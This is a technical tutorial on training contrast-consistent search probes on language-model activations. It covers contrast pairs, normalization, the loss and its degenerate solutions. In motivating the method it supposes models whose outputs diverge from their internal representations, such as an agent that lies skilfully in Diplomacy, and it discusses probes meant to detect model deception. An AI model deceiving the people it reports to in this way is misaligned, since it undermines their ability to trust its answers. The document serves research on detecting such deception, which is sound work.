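# Training a contrast-consistent search probe: contrast pairs, normalization, the loss and its degenerate solutions

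## What contrast-consistent search does and what it needs

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a small classifier on a language model's internal activations to separate true statements from false ones. It doesn't need labels marking which statements are true. Instead, it uses pairs made of a statement and its negation, and relies on the fact that exactly one of the two is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced the method in December 2022 in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

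### Activations, probes and the sigmoid

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is usually hundreds or thousands of numbers long. In a model that processes text from left to right, the last token's activation can carry information about all the text before it, so CCS usually uses that activation.

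A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations while the language model itself stays fixed. They use probes to test whether the activations contain some piece of information, such as the sentiment of a review or the truth of a sentence. CCS normally uses a linear probe, which consists of a weight vector θ, with one weight for each number in the activation, and a single extra number b, the bias. The probe multiplies each entry of the activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. The result is a score z, which can be any number. A function called the sigmoid then squeezes the score into the range between 0 and 1:

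σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid maps a score of 0 to 0.5, large positive scores to values near 1 and large negative scores to values near 0. Suppose an activation had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had weights (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and bias 0.1. The score would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2, and the sigmoid of 1.2 is about 0.77. CCS treats that output as the probability that the text is true.

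θ is a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along it an activation lies. A linear probe can therefore detect truth only if the model's activations for true and false texts differ along some direction. Burns and colleagues mention that nonlinear probes can also work, but the linear version is standard.

Researchers usually train such a probe with logistic regression on labeled data. They collect statements, label each as true or false, and adjust θ and b until the outputs match the labels. Most probes for lie detection are still trained this way. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares probes that include a logistic regression trained on the truth values of simple factual statements and another probe trained to predict whether the model replied honestly or deceptively.

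### Why anyone would do without the labels

If human annotators share a misconception, the probe that best fits their labels tracks what people believe, and high accuracy on those labels will not reveal the problem. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to avoid human labels in some cases, since a model may represent human beliefs as well as what it has learned about the facts. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) describes the advantage of CCS more narrowly, saying that it does not assume the model's truth values agree with those of human annotators. CCS can also be useful for questions that have no labels because nobody can check the answers.

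Asking the model directly can be unreliable because its output can differ from what its activations represent. Burns and colleagues attribute this difference to training. A model trained to imitate human text may learn to repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained to produce text people rate highly may produce errors that the raters cannot detect. They also give the example of an agent trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying to one another. Such an agent might lie skilfully while its activations still represent the statement as false. This example only motivates the method, since the 2022 experiments included no model that was actively deceiving anyone.

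### The procedure in five steps

1. **Make pairs.** For each yes-no question, write one text that answers it "Yes" (x⁺) and one that answers it "No" (x⁻). "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form such a contrast pair, and any two mutually exclusive answers will do.
2. **Extract activations.** Run both texts through the language model and save the activation at the last token of a chosen layer.
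3. **Normalize.** Subtract the mean activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for the "No" texts, so that the probe cannot simply learn which word the text ends in.
4. **Minimize the loss.** Adjust θ and b so that the two probabilities in each pair sum to about one and do not both sit near one half.
5. **Average the two probabilities.** For a new question, average the probability of x⁺ with one minus the probability of x⁻, and answer according to whether the result exceeds 0.5.

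Suppose a trained probe gives 0.77 to the "Yes" text about cats and 0.31 to the "No" text. The fifth step averages 0.77 and 0.69 (1 − 0.31) to get 0.73. The answer is "Yes" if high numbers mean "true" for this probe, which the loss does not determine. The 0.73 also does not mean that the answer has a 73% chance of being right. Burns and colleagues list the calibration of these probabilities among the improvements still to be made.

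None of the five steps uses labels or changes the language model's weights. Training also takes little compute, because once the activations are saved, only one linear probe has to be fitted.

### Two preconditions

CCS can find a truth direction only if the model's activations contain one. According to Burns and colleagues, this requires that the model be capable of evaluating whether a statement is true and that it actually do so while processing the text. A model that cannot add will have nothing in its activations about whether 22 + 59 = 237. The second condition can fail even when the first holds, because predicting the next word may not require the model to evaluate the statement. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear exactly when the two conditions hold.

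A partial check is to train a logistic regression with labels on the same activations. Its accuracy is the supervised ceiling. On a balanced task with two answers, a ceiling near 50% means that a linear probe can't separate the answers at that layer, so running CCS there is a waste of time. A high ceiling shows that a usable direction exists, but doesn't guarantee that CCS will find it.

This check needs labels, but CCS is meant for cases where labels are missing or suspect. In practice, one can measure the ceiling on easier questions of a similar kind and hope that harder ones behave the same way. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes undetected failure as a serious danger for all label-free methods, since a method may fail without anyone noticing when nobody can check the answers.

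### The original test

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models that were common in 2022: RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0. They used ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, entailment between sentences, story endings, reading questions and common sense. They phrased each dataset's questions using about nine templates, which are fixed wordings with slots for the question and answer. They drew 1,000 examples with balanced labels from each dataset (COPA, a dataset of causes and effects, has only 500), then trained on 60% and tested on the rest. They ran each training ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss.

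"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compares CCS with zero-shot prompting and a supervised ceiling. Zero-shot prompting asks the model the question and takes the answer to which the model gives the higher probability. A calibrated version also shifts the threshold until half of the predictions fall on each side, which raised accuracy by about five points. The table gives mean accuracy in percent over all datasets and templates.

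| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 |
| Mean without T0 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The mean leaves out T0 because T0's developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The main result was CCS's four-point lead over calibrated prompting, which was surprising for a method that uses no labels or model outputs. But T5 accounts for well over half of that lead, and the average lead across the other four models is just under two points. CCS also closes only about a quarter of the gap between calibrated prompting and the ceiling. The scoring helped CCS somewhat, because Burns and colleagues scored each probe under whichever reading, "high means true" or "high means false",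 was more accurate on the test set, so no CCS score could fall below 50%.

GPT-J is the only one of the six models that generates text strictly from left to right, as most later chat models do. On GPT-J, CCS reached 61.7%, against a ceiling of 78.1%, so the activations evidently held a good deal of information about the right answers that CCS did not find.

CCS's accuracy varied less from one template to another than calibrated prompting's did, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1.

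Burns and colleagues also tested whether activations stay informative when outputs go wrong. They put a series of absurdly wrong answers in front of each question, such as a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. That looks like the separation between output and representation that motivated the method, but a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect on the models' behaviour, so the drop may have come from the prefix being strange rather than false. The robust CCS result also used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which takes in the question. With activations from the decoder, which produces the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, much as zero-shot accuracy had.

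### Software

Burns and colleagues released their code with the paper, but it reportedly has bugs. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned list, reports that the linear probe lacks its sigmoid, so its outputs can fall outside the range between 0 and 1. According to the list, the code also normalizes the data before splitting it into training and test sets, and rescales the activations differently from the paper's description. The list marks another bug, an indentation error in the training loop, as fixed.

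CCS-Lib, a Python package by Laurito and colleagues, is a better starting point. Given the names of a Hugging Face model and dataset, a single command extracts the activations, fits a probe for each layer and trains a supervised logistic regression as an upper bound. The package includes the original CCS and a revised version with a faster optimizer (L-BFGS instead of Adam) and a learned scaling step meant to determine which side means "true". The default is VINC, a related method that finds its direction by eigendecomposition, so anyone who wants CCS has to select it.

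### How researchers use it today

Early hopes for CCS as a working safety tool have faded. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues had been keen to apply it, but came to believe, with over 95% confidence, that it was unlikely to help directly in implementing alignment strategies. Researchers now mostly use CCS as a baseline for newer methods or study it in its own right.

CCS tends to do badly as a baseline. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) included it among 16 methods for detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported content in a model's answers. The paper reports AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucinated answer as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing gives 50%. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, CCS scored 55.5%, while SAPLMA, a probe trained with labels, scored 81.0%. The setting is fairly different from the original one, since the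 benchmark judges answers that the model itself generated and by default averages the activations over all the answer's tokens.

*Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) reports a result that is harder to explain away, because the paper used plain factual statements and built a contrast pair from each. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CCS classified 63.2% of the statements correctly, while simply asking the model whether each statement was true gave 85.4%. The probe was a small neural network rather than a linear one, so the comparison is not exact, but prompting clearly beat CCS here, by 22 points, reversing the order found in 2022.

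Other recent work is more favorable to CCS. Canavan and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, and CCS reached an AUROC of about 75% when the training set held equal numbers of each. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) treats a CCS probe's output as the model's internal estimate of truth and builds new measures from it.

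The method's accuracy depends heavily on the data. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes on one layer of Llama-2-7b for nine datasets, with 30 random starts each. Probes that used the activation at the answer word averaged 99% accuracy on simple statements about cities, 87% on film reviews and 54% on RTE, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

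## Building the contrast pairs

CCS uses no labels, so everything the probe can learn about truth has to come from the pairs. The pairs also matter more than the loss. Burns and colleagues tried a much cruder method on the same pairs. It subtracts one activation in each pair from the other and takes the direction along which these differences vary most. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for CCS.

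### What a pair must satisfy

Exactly one of the two texts in a pair must be true. Texts that merely exclude each other can both be false, as with "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Madrid", and the loss would still reward a probe for giving one of them a high probability. Vague claims cause similar trouble, since sometimes neither "the soup is hot" nor its negation is clearly true.

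The two texts should also differ in as little else as possible. Schouten and Bloem point out that any yes-no property obeys the rule that CCS relies on. If one text in each pair is cheerful and the other gloomy, the probabilities of "this text is cheerful" sum to one, just as the probabilities of "this text is true" do.

A difference between x⁺ and x⁻ does more harm when it switches sides from pair to pair than when it always falls on the same side. If every x⁺ ends in "Yes" and every x⁻ in "No", normalization can mostly remove the difference by subtracting each set's own mean. Truth survives normalization because x⁺ is true in some pairs and x⁻ in others. Any other property that switches sides this way also survives, and the loss cannot distinguish it from truth.

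### Five formats

The table shows one pair in each of the common formats. The dots mark the place where the two texts differ.

| Format | Shared text | x⁺ | x⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Anna sold her car in May. Does this imply that Anna owned a car, yes or no? … | yes | no |
| Task label | "The plot dragged and I left early." Is the sentiment of this review negative or positive? … | negative | positive |
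| Numbered choice | "The striker scored twice in the final." Choice 1: business. Choice 2: sports. The topic of this example is … | choice 1 | choice 2 |
| Whole sentence | How do you stop a door from swinging shut? … | Push a wedge under it. | Pull the wedge out from under it. |
| Negation | The city of Bhopal is … in India. | (nothing) | not |

The question format is the most general because it can turn any claim into a pair. Canavan and colleagues use the form "Is [claim] true?" followed by "Yes" or "No". Task labels fit classification datasets more naturally. The plus and minus signs in x⁺ and x⁻ only name the two sides of a pair, and Burns and colleagues used "negative" for x⁺ in their review datasets.

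Numbered choices handle tasks with more than two possible answers. DBpedia, a dataset drawn from Wikipedia, has 14 topics. For each text, Burns and colleagues picked one wrong topic at random, then randomly assigned the right and wrong topics to choice 1 and choice 2. The random placement is essential because if the right topic always came first, every x⁺ would be true, and normalization would remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "1" and "2".

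PIQA, a dataset about everyday physical tasks, uses whole-sentence answers. These read naturally, but the two texts in a pair can differ in many words, and those words vary from pair to pair, so subtracting an average removes little of the difference.

Negation comes closest to the logical idea behind CCS, but it has caused the most problems. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) use a variant that keeps the statement the same and changes the verdict after it. For example, the statement "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" is described as correct in one text and incorrect in the other.

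### Which activation to read

Researchers usually read the activation either at the answer word or at a period placed after it. Schouten and Bloem compared the two positions on nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama-2-7b. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Answer word | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 91 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 100 |
| Cities | 99 | 99 |
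| Amazon reviews | 93 | 93 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 87 |
| EntailmentBank (school science) | 79 | 82 |
| SNLI (picture descriptions) | 71 | 85 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 59 | 48 |
| RTE (entailment) | 54 | 54 |

Neither position is better overall, so it makes sense to save both. When the answers are whole sentences, the period has the advantage of being the same final token in both texts, whereas their last words usually differ.

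In a model that processes text left to right, the activations must be taken at or after the first word that differs between the two texts. At the question mark before "Yes" or "No", the model has processed the same text in both cases, so the two activations are identical. The probe then gives both texts the same probability p, whatever its weights, and the final average is ½(p + 1 − p) = 0.5 for every question.

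The same mistake is easy to make with models such as T5, which have a separate encoder and decoder. If the question goes to the encoder and the answer to the decoder, the encoder receives the same input for both members of a contrast pair and produces identical activations, so only the decoder's activations are usable. To read the encoder, Burns and colleagues put both the question and the answer into it and gave the decoder an empty string. They used the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0, based on which generally gave the lower loss.

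The label word doesn't have to come last. In one DeBERTa test, Burns and colleagues placed "positive" or "negative" in an opening sentence, followed it with the review and read the last token's activation as usual. CCS reached 93.7% accuracy on Amazon reviews. The last token was the same in both texts, so its activation must have carried information about the earlier label and how it fitted the review.

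### COPA: answers that also differ in sentiment

COPA asks which of two options is the more plausible cause or effect of an event. In one item, a host serves dinner, and the possible effects are "His guests were gracious" and "His guests went hungry". The two texts in a contrast pair differ only in whether they end in "choice 1" or "choice 2", but each choice stands for a whole sentence, and the sentences often differ in sentiment as well as plausibility.

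Schouten and Bloem ranked directions in activation space by how consistently the two members of each pair took opposite values along them. In the COPA examples with the most extreme values on the top-ranked direction, high values went with the unpleasant option. The option with hungry guests scored 3.23 and the one with gracious guests −2.25. For a smoke alarm going off, "I burnt my dinner" scored 3.06 and "I lit a candle" −2.18. The unpleasant option is implausible in the first example and plausible in the second, so the direction doesn't track the right answer. When someone pushes the gas pedal, neither "The car accelerated" nor "The car door opened" is especially unpleasant, and both scored close to zero.

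The leading direction predicted the right answer 53% of the time, and the second direction did so 70% of the time. The best of the 30 CCS probes reached 68%, and the median was 55%. Llama-2-7b's activations therefore contained usable information about the answers, but sentiment produced a cleaner contrast. A probe that outputs 0.95 and 0.05 according to sentiment has a lower loss than one that outputs 0.85 and 0.15 according to truth, because both pairs sum to one and the loss is lower for more extreme values.

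Schouten and Bloem inferred sentiment from reading examples and did not test the direction against sentiment labels. They also needed truth labels to discover that the second direction was the useful one. Still, the case is a useful warning because nobody deliberately added the rival feature, unlike the distractors that Farquhar and colleagues inserted.

### Negating with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS on simple sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The sentences came from two datasets, one of scientific facts and one about companies. They ran the sentences through the 60-layer LLaMA 30b and took the activations at the last token before the period. The period itself had given similar results in early tests. They normalized the activations as Burns and colleagues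 had done. The probe behind the figures below was a small neural network with one hidden layer.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) | Mean output, affirmative | Mean output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |

The losses are very low compared with the 0.25 loss of a probe that always outputs 0.5. Yet accuracy ranged only from 50% to 57% across training runs, and 50% is the lowest possible score.

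The last two columns show why. About half of the sentences in each group were true, so a probe that tracked truth would average about 0.5 on both. On layers 60 and 56, the probes had instead learned which sentences contained a negation. On layer 52, they had reduced the loss in some other way and were no more accurate.

Subtracting the means should have hidden the negation, but this works much less reliably when the probe is a neural network than when it is linear. That may not fully explain the poor results, since Levinstein and Herrmann got similar ones with a variety of methods. Negation also strongly affects activations. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that a single direction approximately separates the activations of affirmative prompts from those of prompts containing "not".

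Training with labels did not solve the problem either. Levinstein and Herrmann trained supervised probes on affirmative statements about other topics, and these classified 81–83% of the scientific facts correctly but only 37–41% of the negated ones. Scores that far below 50% suggest that the probes partly responded to the underlying fact regardless of the "not". Adding the original facts and 550 labeled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

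### Truth and polarity share a subspace

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation for these below-chance scores. They call the grammatical category of a sentence, affirmative or negated, its polarity, and approximate each activation **a** as follows:

**a** ≈ **μ** + τ **t**_G + τp **t**_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, while p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector **μ** is the dataset's mean activation, computed separately for the affirmative and negated versions. The general truth direction **t**_G points from false to true for both kinds of statement. Along the polarity-sensitive direction **t**_P, true affirmative statements score higher than false ones, but negated statements come out in the opposite order. This direction therefore tracks whether the statement would be correct without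 the "not".

For example, suppose **t**_G is 2 units long and lies along the first axis, **t**_P is 1.5 units long and lies along the second, and we have already removed the means.

| Statement | τ | p | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal is in India | 1 | 1 | (2, 1.5) |
| Bhopal is in France | −1 | 1 | (−2, −1.5) |
| Bhopal is not in France | 1 | −1 | (2, −1.5) |
| Bhopal is not in India | −1 | −1 | (−2, 1.5) |

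Pairing "Bhopal is in India" with "Bhopal is in France" reverses both the truth coordinate (±2) and the country coordinate (±1.5), so a probe can use any mixture of them. With weights (0.5, 1), the two statements score 2.5 and −2.5, and the probe appears to separate them perfectly. But the true statement "Bhopal is not in France" scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the probe classifies it as false.

Pairing "in India" with "not in India" reverses only the first coordinate. The second coordinate is 1.5 for both texts, so a probe that relied on it would give them the same probability and have a higher loss. On this model, negation pairs are the better choice, as long as normalization removes the trace of the word "not".

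The model fits the data fairly well. On layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, **t**_G separated true from false statements of both polarities with an AUROC of 0.98. Two directions accounted for over 60% of the truth-related variance, but only about 10% of all variance in the raw activations. Adding German statements and sentences joined by "and" or "or" revealed no significant third direction. Schouten and Bloem later varied the country and the polarity of statements about cities and found similar structure in Llama-2-7b. One direction tracked whether the statement was true, another tracked whether it would be true without "not", and another tracked whether it contained "not".

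Bürger and colleagues also trained CCS on affirmative-negated pairs. Its accuracy averaged 84.8% on topics absent from the training data, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression. The standard deviation across 20 runs was 6.4 points for CCS and 0.7 for logistic regression. CCS still did far better than in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment. The two experiments used different models, layers and statements, so it's hard to say which difference mattered most.

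The layer is one likely reason. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured how much truth-related variance each direction explains at different layers of a model. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% and the general one about 10%. By the middle layers, the general direction explained the larger share. The paper places layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues studied, in this transition.

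Post-training can matter too. In *Represented but misread* (2026), a probe trained on simple statements from the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B put negated statements in the wrong order. Its d′, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, was −1.28 for OLMo and −1.43 for Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, the values were 0.69 and 3.05. A middle or later layer of an instruction-tuned model is therefore the safer choice for negation pairs.

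### Polarity-Aware CCS

In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal use polarity to test the trained probe. They take a safe and a harmful statement on the same subject, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead", and add "Yes" and "No" to each, which makes four texts. They train an ordinary CCS probe on the "Yes" and "No" pairs and then check whether its probabilities for the four texts are consistent with one another.

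Write s⁺ and s⁻ for the probabilities of the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for those of the harmful one. The two metrics are:

Polar Consistency = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

Contradiction Index = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

A probe that accepts the safe statement should reject the harmful one, so s⁺ should be close to h⁻, and s⁻ close to h⁺. Polar Consistency is then near zero. It is negative when the probe prefers the safe statement with one ending and the harmful statement with the other. The Contradiction Index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both.

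| Simulated case | s⁺ | s⁻ | h⁺ | h⁻ | Polar Consistency | Contradiction Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Contradictory | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
| No clear polarity | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Neither metric is enough alone. The case without clear polarity has a lower Contradiction Index than the coherent one, and only its Polar Consistency reveals the problem. A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a perfect Polar Consistency of 0 but a Contradiction Index of 0.5. Both metrics also stay the same if the safe and harmful statements are swapped, so they cannot show which the probe favors.

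Sadiekh and colleagues built a mixed dataset of 622 pairs, some rephrased and some negated, and another of 625 pairs that all used "not". In the second dataset, 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones contained "not", so the word alone was a weak clue to whether a statement was harmful. They also made a control dataset by replacing each "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". A probe that separated the control statements just as well could not have been relying on the meaning of "not".

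The tests covered 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. The probes separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy on 28% of layers in models with at least 2 billion parameters, but on only 1.6% of layers in smaller models. The comparisons of the two metrics used only layers with at least 62.5% accuracy, and selecting those layers requires labels.

In the larger models, switching between the mixed and "not" datasets changed Polar Consistency by 0.030 and the Contradiction Index by 0.073 on average. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed them by 0.274 and 0.322. This is good evidence that the probes responded to the meaning of "not" rather than just to an extra word in the sentence. Instruction-tuned models tended to have higher accuracy and lower values on both metrics.

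The probes were still far from coherent. Even in the larger models' layers where accuracy was at least 75%, the median Contradiction Index was 0.41, not much better than the 0.5 of an uninformative probe.

### Checks before training

A sample of about 50 pairs is enough to catch many of these problems.

1. Read each pair and ask whether exactly one text is true. Remove or rewrite the kinds of question for which both answers, or neither, could be right.

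2. Print the tokens at the position where you plan to read the activation, and subtract the two activations in each pair. If the result is zero everywhere, the model has not yet seen the answer at that position, or the encoder never received it.

3. Note which text in each pair is longer, more pleasant or negated. Nobody needs to know the right answers for this. Be suspicious of any difference that is present in most pairs but switches between x⁺ and x⁻, as sentiment does in COPA.

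4. Check how the correct answers are distributed. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail when one answer is right much more often than the other, a situation that the original experiments avoided by balancing the labels. With numbered choices, random placement is enough. With claims, one can negate a random half of them. If 80% were true at first, the new share is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%, and this works without knowing which ones are true. It does bring polarity into the data, which makes the next check more important.

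5. Write a few dozen easy facts in four forms: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, negated and false. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses this design to separate truth from polarity. Subtract the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones, once for the affirmative forms and once for the negated forms. In the Bhopal example this gives (4, 3) and (4, −3), whose cosine similarity is 7/25 = 0.28. A negative value means that the polarity-sensitive part is larger than the general one, and that another layer or an instruction-tuned model may work better.

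6. Rank the contrastive directions, as Schouten and Bloem did, and see whether one stands out. On Amazon reviews the first was clearly ahead, on COPA the top two stood out together, and on SNLI the ranking was flatter still. The flatter rankings belonged to the datasets on which CCS gave unreliable results. If the ranking is flat, read the pairs with the most extreme values on the leading direction to find out what else the two texts have been contrasting.

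## Normalizing the activations, template by template

On raw activations, a probe can satisfy the loss by detecting which label word each text ends in, without any information about the questions.

### The always-yes solution

If the word "Yes" adds 4 to one coordinate of the activation and "No" subtracts 4 from it, a probe with weight 1 on that coordinate, zero weights elsewhere and no bias gives every x⁺ a probability of σ(4) = 0.982 and every x⁻ a probability of σ(−4) = 0.018. The two sum to one and neither is near one half, and the loss measures only these two properties. Doubling the weight moves the probabilities to 0.9997 and 0.0003. The loss approaches zero as the weight grows, so even a probe that answered every question correctly could not have a lower loss.

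This probe answers "yes" to everything, so it is right half the time on balanced data. It is also easy to find. If truth contributes only ±1 to the activations, a probe that uses truth needs a weight four times as large to reach the same loss.

### Subtracting the two means

Write φ(x) for the activation of text x, and n for the number of pairs. Burns and colleagues define the two means and the normalized activations φ̃ as follows:

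μ⁺ = (1/n) Σ φ(xᵢ⁺)  μ⁻ = (1/n) Σ φ(xᵢ⁻)

φ̃(xᵢ⁺) = φ(xᵢ⁺) − μ⁺  φ̃(xᵢ⁻) = φ(xᵢ⁻) − μ⁻

In the example, the label coordinate is 4 for every x⁺ and −4 for every x⁻, so subtracting each group's mean makes it zero everywhere. The truth coordinate is +1 for half of the x⁺ texts and −1 for the other half, so its mean is already zero and the subtraction doesn't change it.

The normalized activations of x⁺ have a mean of zero, so for any weight vector θ, the projections θ·φ̃(xᵢ⁺) also average to zero and can't all be positive. Adding a bias b doesn't make the always-yes solution possible, because that solution needs a positive average score for x⁺ and a negative one for x⁻, and the bias moves both averages to b.

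The probe's answer is "yes" when the final average exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when x⁺ has a higher score than x⁻. The bias cancels out of that comparison, so the answer depends only on the sign of θ·d, where d = φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻) is the pair's displacement. Displacements average to zero over the training set, so if a linear probe separates at least one training pair, its answers on that set must include both "yes" and "no". Most of them can still be "yes", since nine projections of 1 and one of −9 also average to zero.

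Normalization doesn't stop a neural network probe from telling the x⁺ and x⁻ groups apart. If the x⁺ activations lie between −1 and 1 on some coordinate and the x⁻ activations mostly lie near −3 or 3, both means can be zero, but a network can still separate the groups by their distance from zero.

### Rescaling

Burns and colleagues also divide each group by a single number, the average length of its activation vectors, and apply a factor of √d, where d here is the number of coordinates. Their wording leaves it slightly unclear where the factor goes, but multiplying by √d after the division is the natural reading, since it brings typical entries to a size of about 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, instead divide each coordinate by its own standard deviation:

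φ̃(xᵢ⁺) = (φ(xᵢ⁺) − μ⁺) / σ⁺  φ̃(xᵢ⁻) = (φ(xᵢ⁻) − μ⁻) / σ⁻

σ⁺ and σ⁻ are vectors of standard deviations, unrelated to the sigmoid. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, both centered at zero, with values of ±10 on one and ±0.5 on the other. The average length is about 10, so the first method rescales the coordinates to ±1.41 and ±0.07. The second rescales both to ±1. If the smaller coordinate encodes truth, a probe needs a weight of about 42 on it to reach a score of 3 after the first method, and a weight of 3 after the second.

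In principle the weights can make up for any rescaling, so both methods allow the same set of probes. Rescaling can still matter when training penalizes large weights. Burns and colleagues call it inessential, but according to *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, it matters a lot with even slight regularization. Roger (2023) reports in *What discovering latent knowledge did and did not find* that the original training used the optimizer's default weight decay of 0.01, a form of regularization that pulls the weights toward zero. Farquhar and colleagues set weight decay to 0.

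When σ⁺ and σ⁻ differ, dividing by them can stop content shared by both texts from canceling in the displacement. Suppose the subject of a question adds 10 to some coordinate in both texts. Without rescaling, the two contributions cancel. If σ⁺ is 5 and σ⁻ is 4, they become 2 and 2.5, which adds −0.5 to the displacement solely because of the subject. Using one shared standard deviation per coordinate avoids this.

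### Why each template needs its own means

The label word's effect on the activation depends on the wording around it. For example, "Yes" after "Does this imply that Anna owned a car?" may shift the activation less than "positive" after a film review. Burns and colleagues therefore normalized each template separately. Pooling the templates would have made a version of the always-yes solution possible again.

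Suppose the label word contributes ±4 in template A and ±2 in template B, and truth contributes ±1 on a second coordinate. In each template, half the questions have the answer "yes" and half have the answer "no". The table gives the values for the x⁺ texts. Each x⁻ text has the same values with the signs reversed.

| Template | Right answer | Raw x⁺ | Pooled means | Separate means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
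| A | yes | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| A | no | (4, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| B | yes | (2, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| B | no | (2, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

The pooled mean of x⁺ on the label coordinate is 3. Subtracting it leaves +1 in template A and −1 in template B. A probe with a weight of 3 on this coordinate assigns 0.953 to one text in each pair and 0.047 to the other, and it classifies every question in A as "yes" and every question in B as "no". A probe with the same weight on the truth coordinate produces the same two probabilities and therefore has the same loss, although it classifies every question correctly and the label probe gets only half right.

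With two templates of equal size, the residue is half the difference between the label word's contributions in the two templates. If the contributions had been ±6 and ±2, the residue would have been ±2, and the template probe would have had the lower loss at any given weight. Subtracting means computed separately for each template removes the residue entirely.

Using a single template also avoids the problem, and Farquhar and colleagues found no major effect when they compared one template with several. A single template was slightly worse on BoolQ, a set of yes-no reading questions, for two of their three models. It was slightly better on film reviews for Chinchilla 70B, with less variation between seeds.

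### When one answer is more common

The mean of x⁺ contains only the label word's contribution if truth averages out, which requires half of the questions to have the answer "yes". Otherwise, subtracting the mean also removes part of the truth signal. Equal numbers of true and false texts don't guarantee this condition, because every dataset of contrast pairs has them, whatever its share of "yes" answers.

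Let π be the fraction of questions whose right answer is "yes", and let truth contribute +1 to a true text and −1 to a false one. The mean truth coordinate of x⁺ is then π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1. Subtracting it gives

- 1 − (2π − 1) = 2(1 − π) when the answer is "yes",
- −1 − (2π − 1) = −2π when the answer is "no".

The variance is π × 4(1 − π)² + (1 − π) × 4π², which simplifies to 4π(1 − π). The x⁻ texts have the same values with the signs reversed.

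| Share of "yes" answers | Truth's variance | Margin of "yes" questions | Margin of "no" questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
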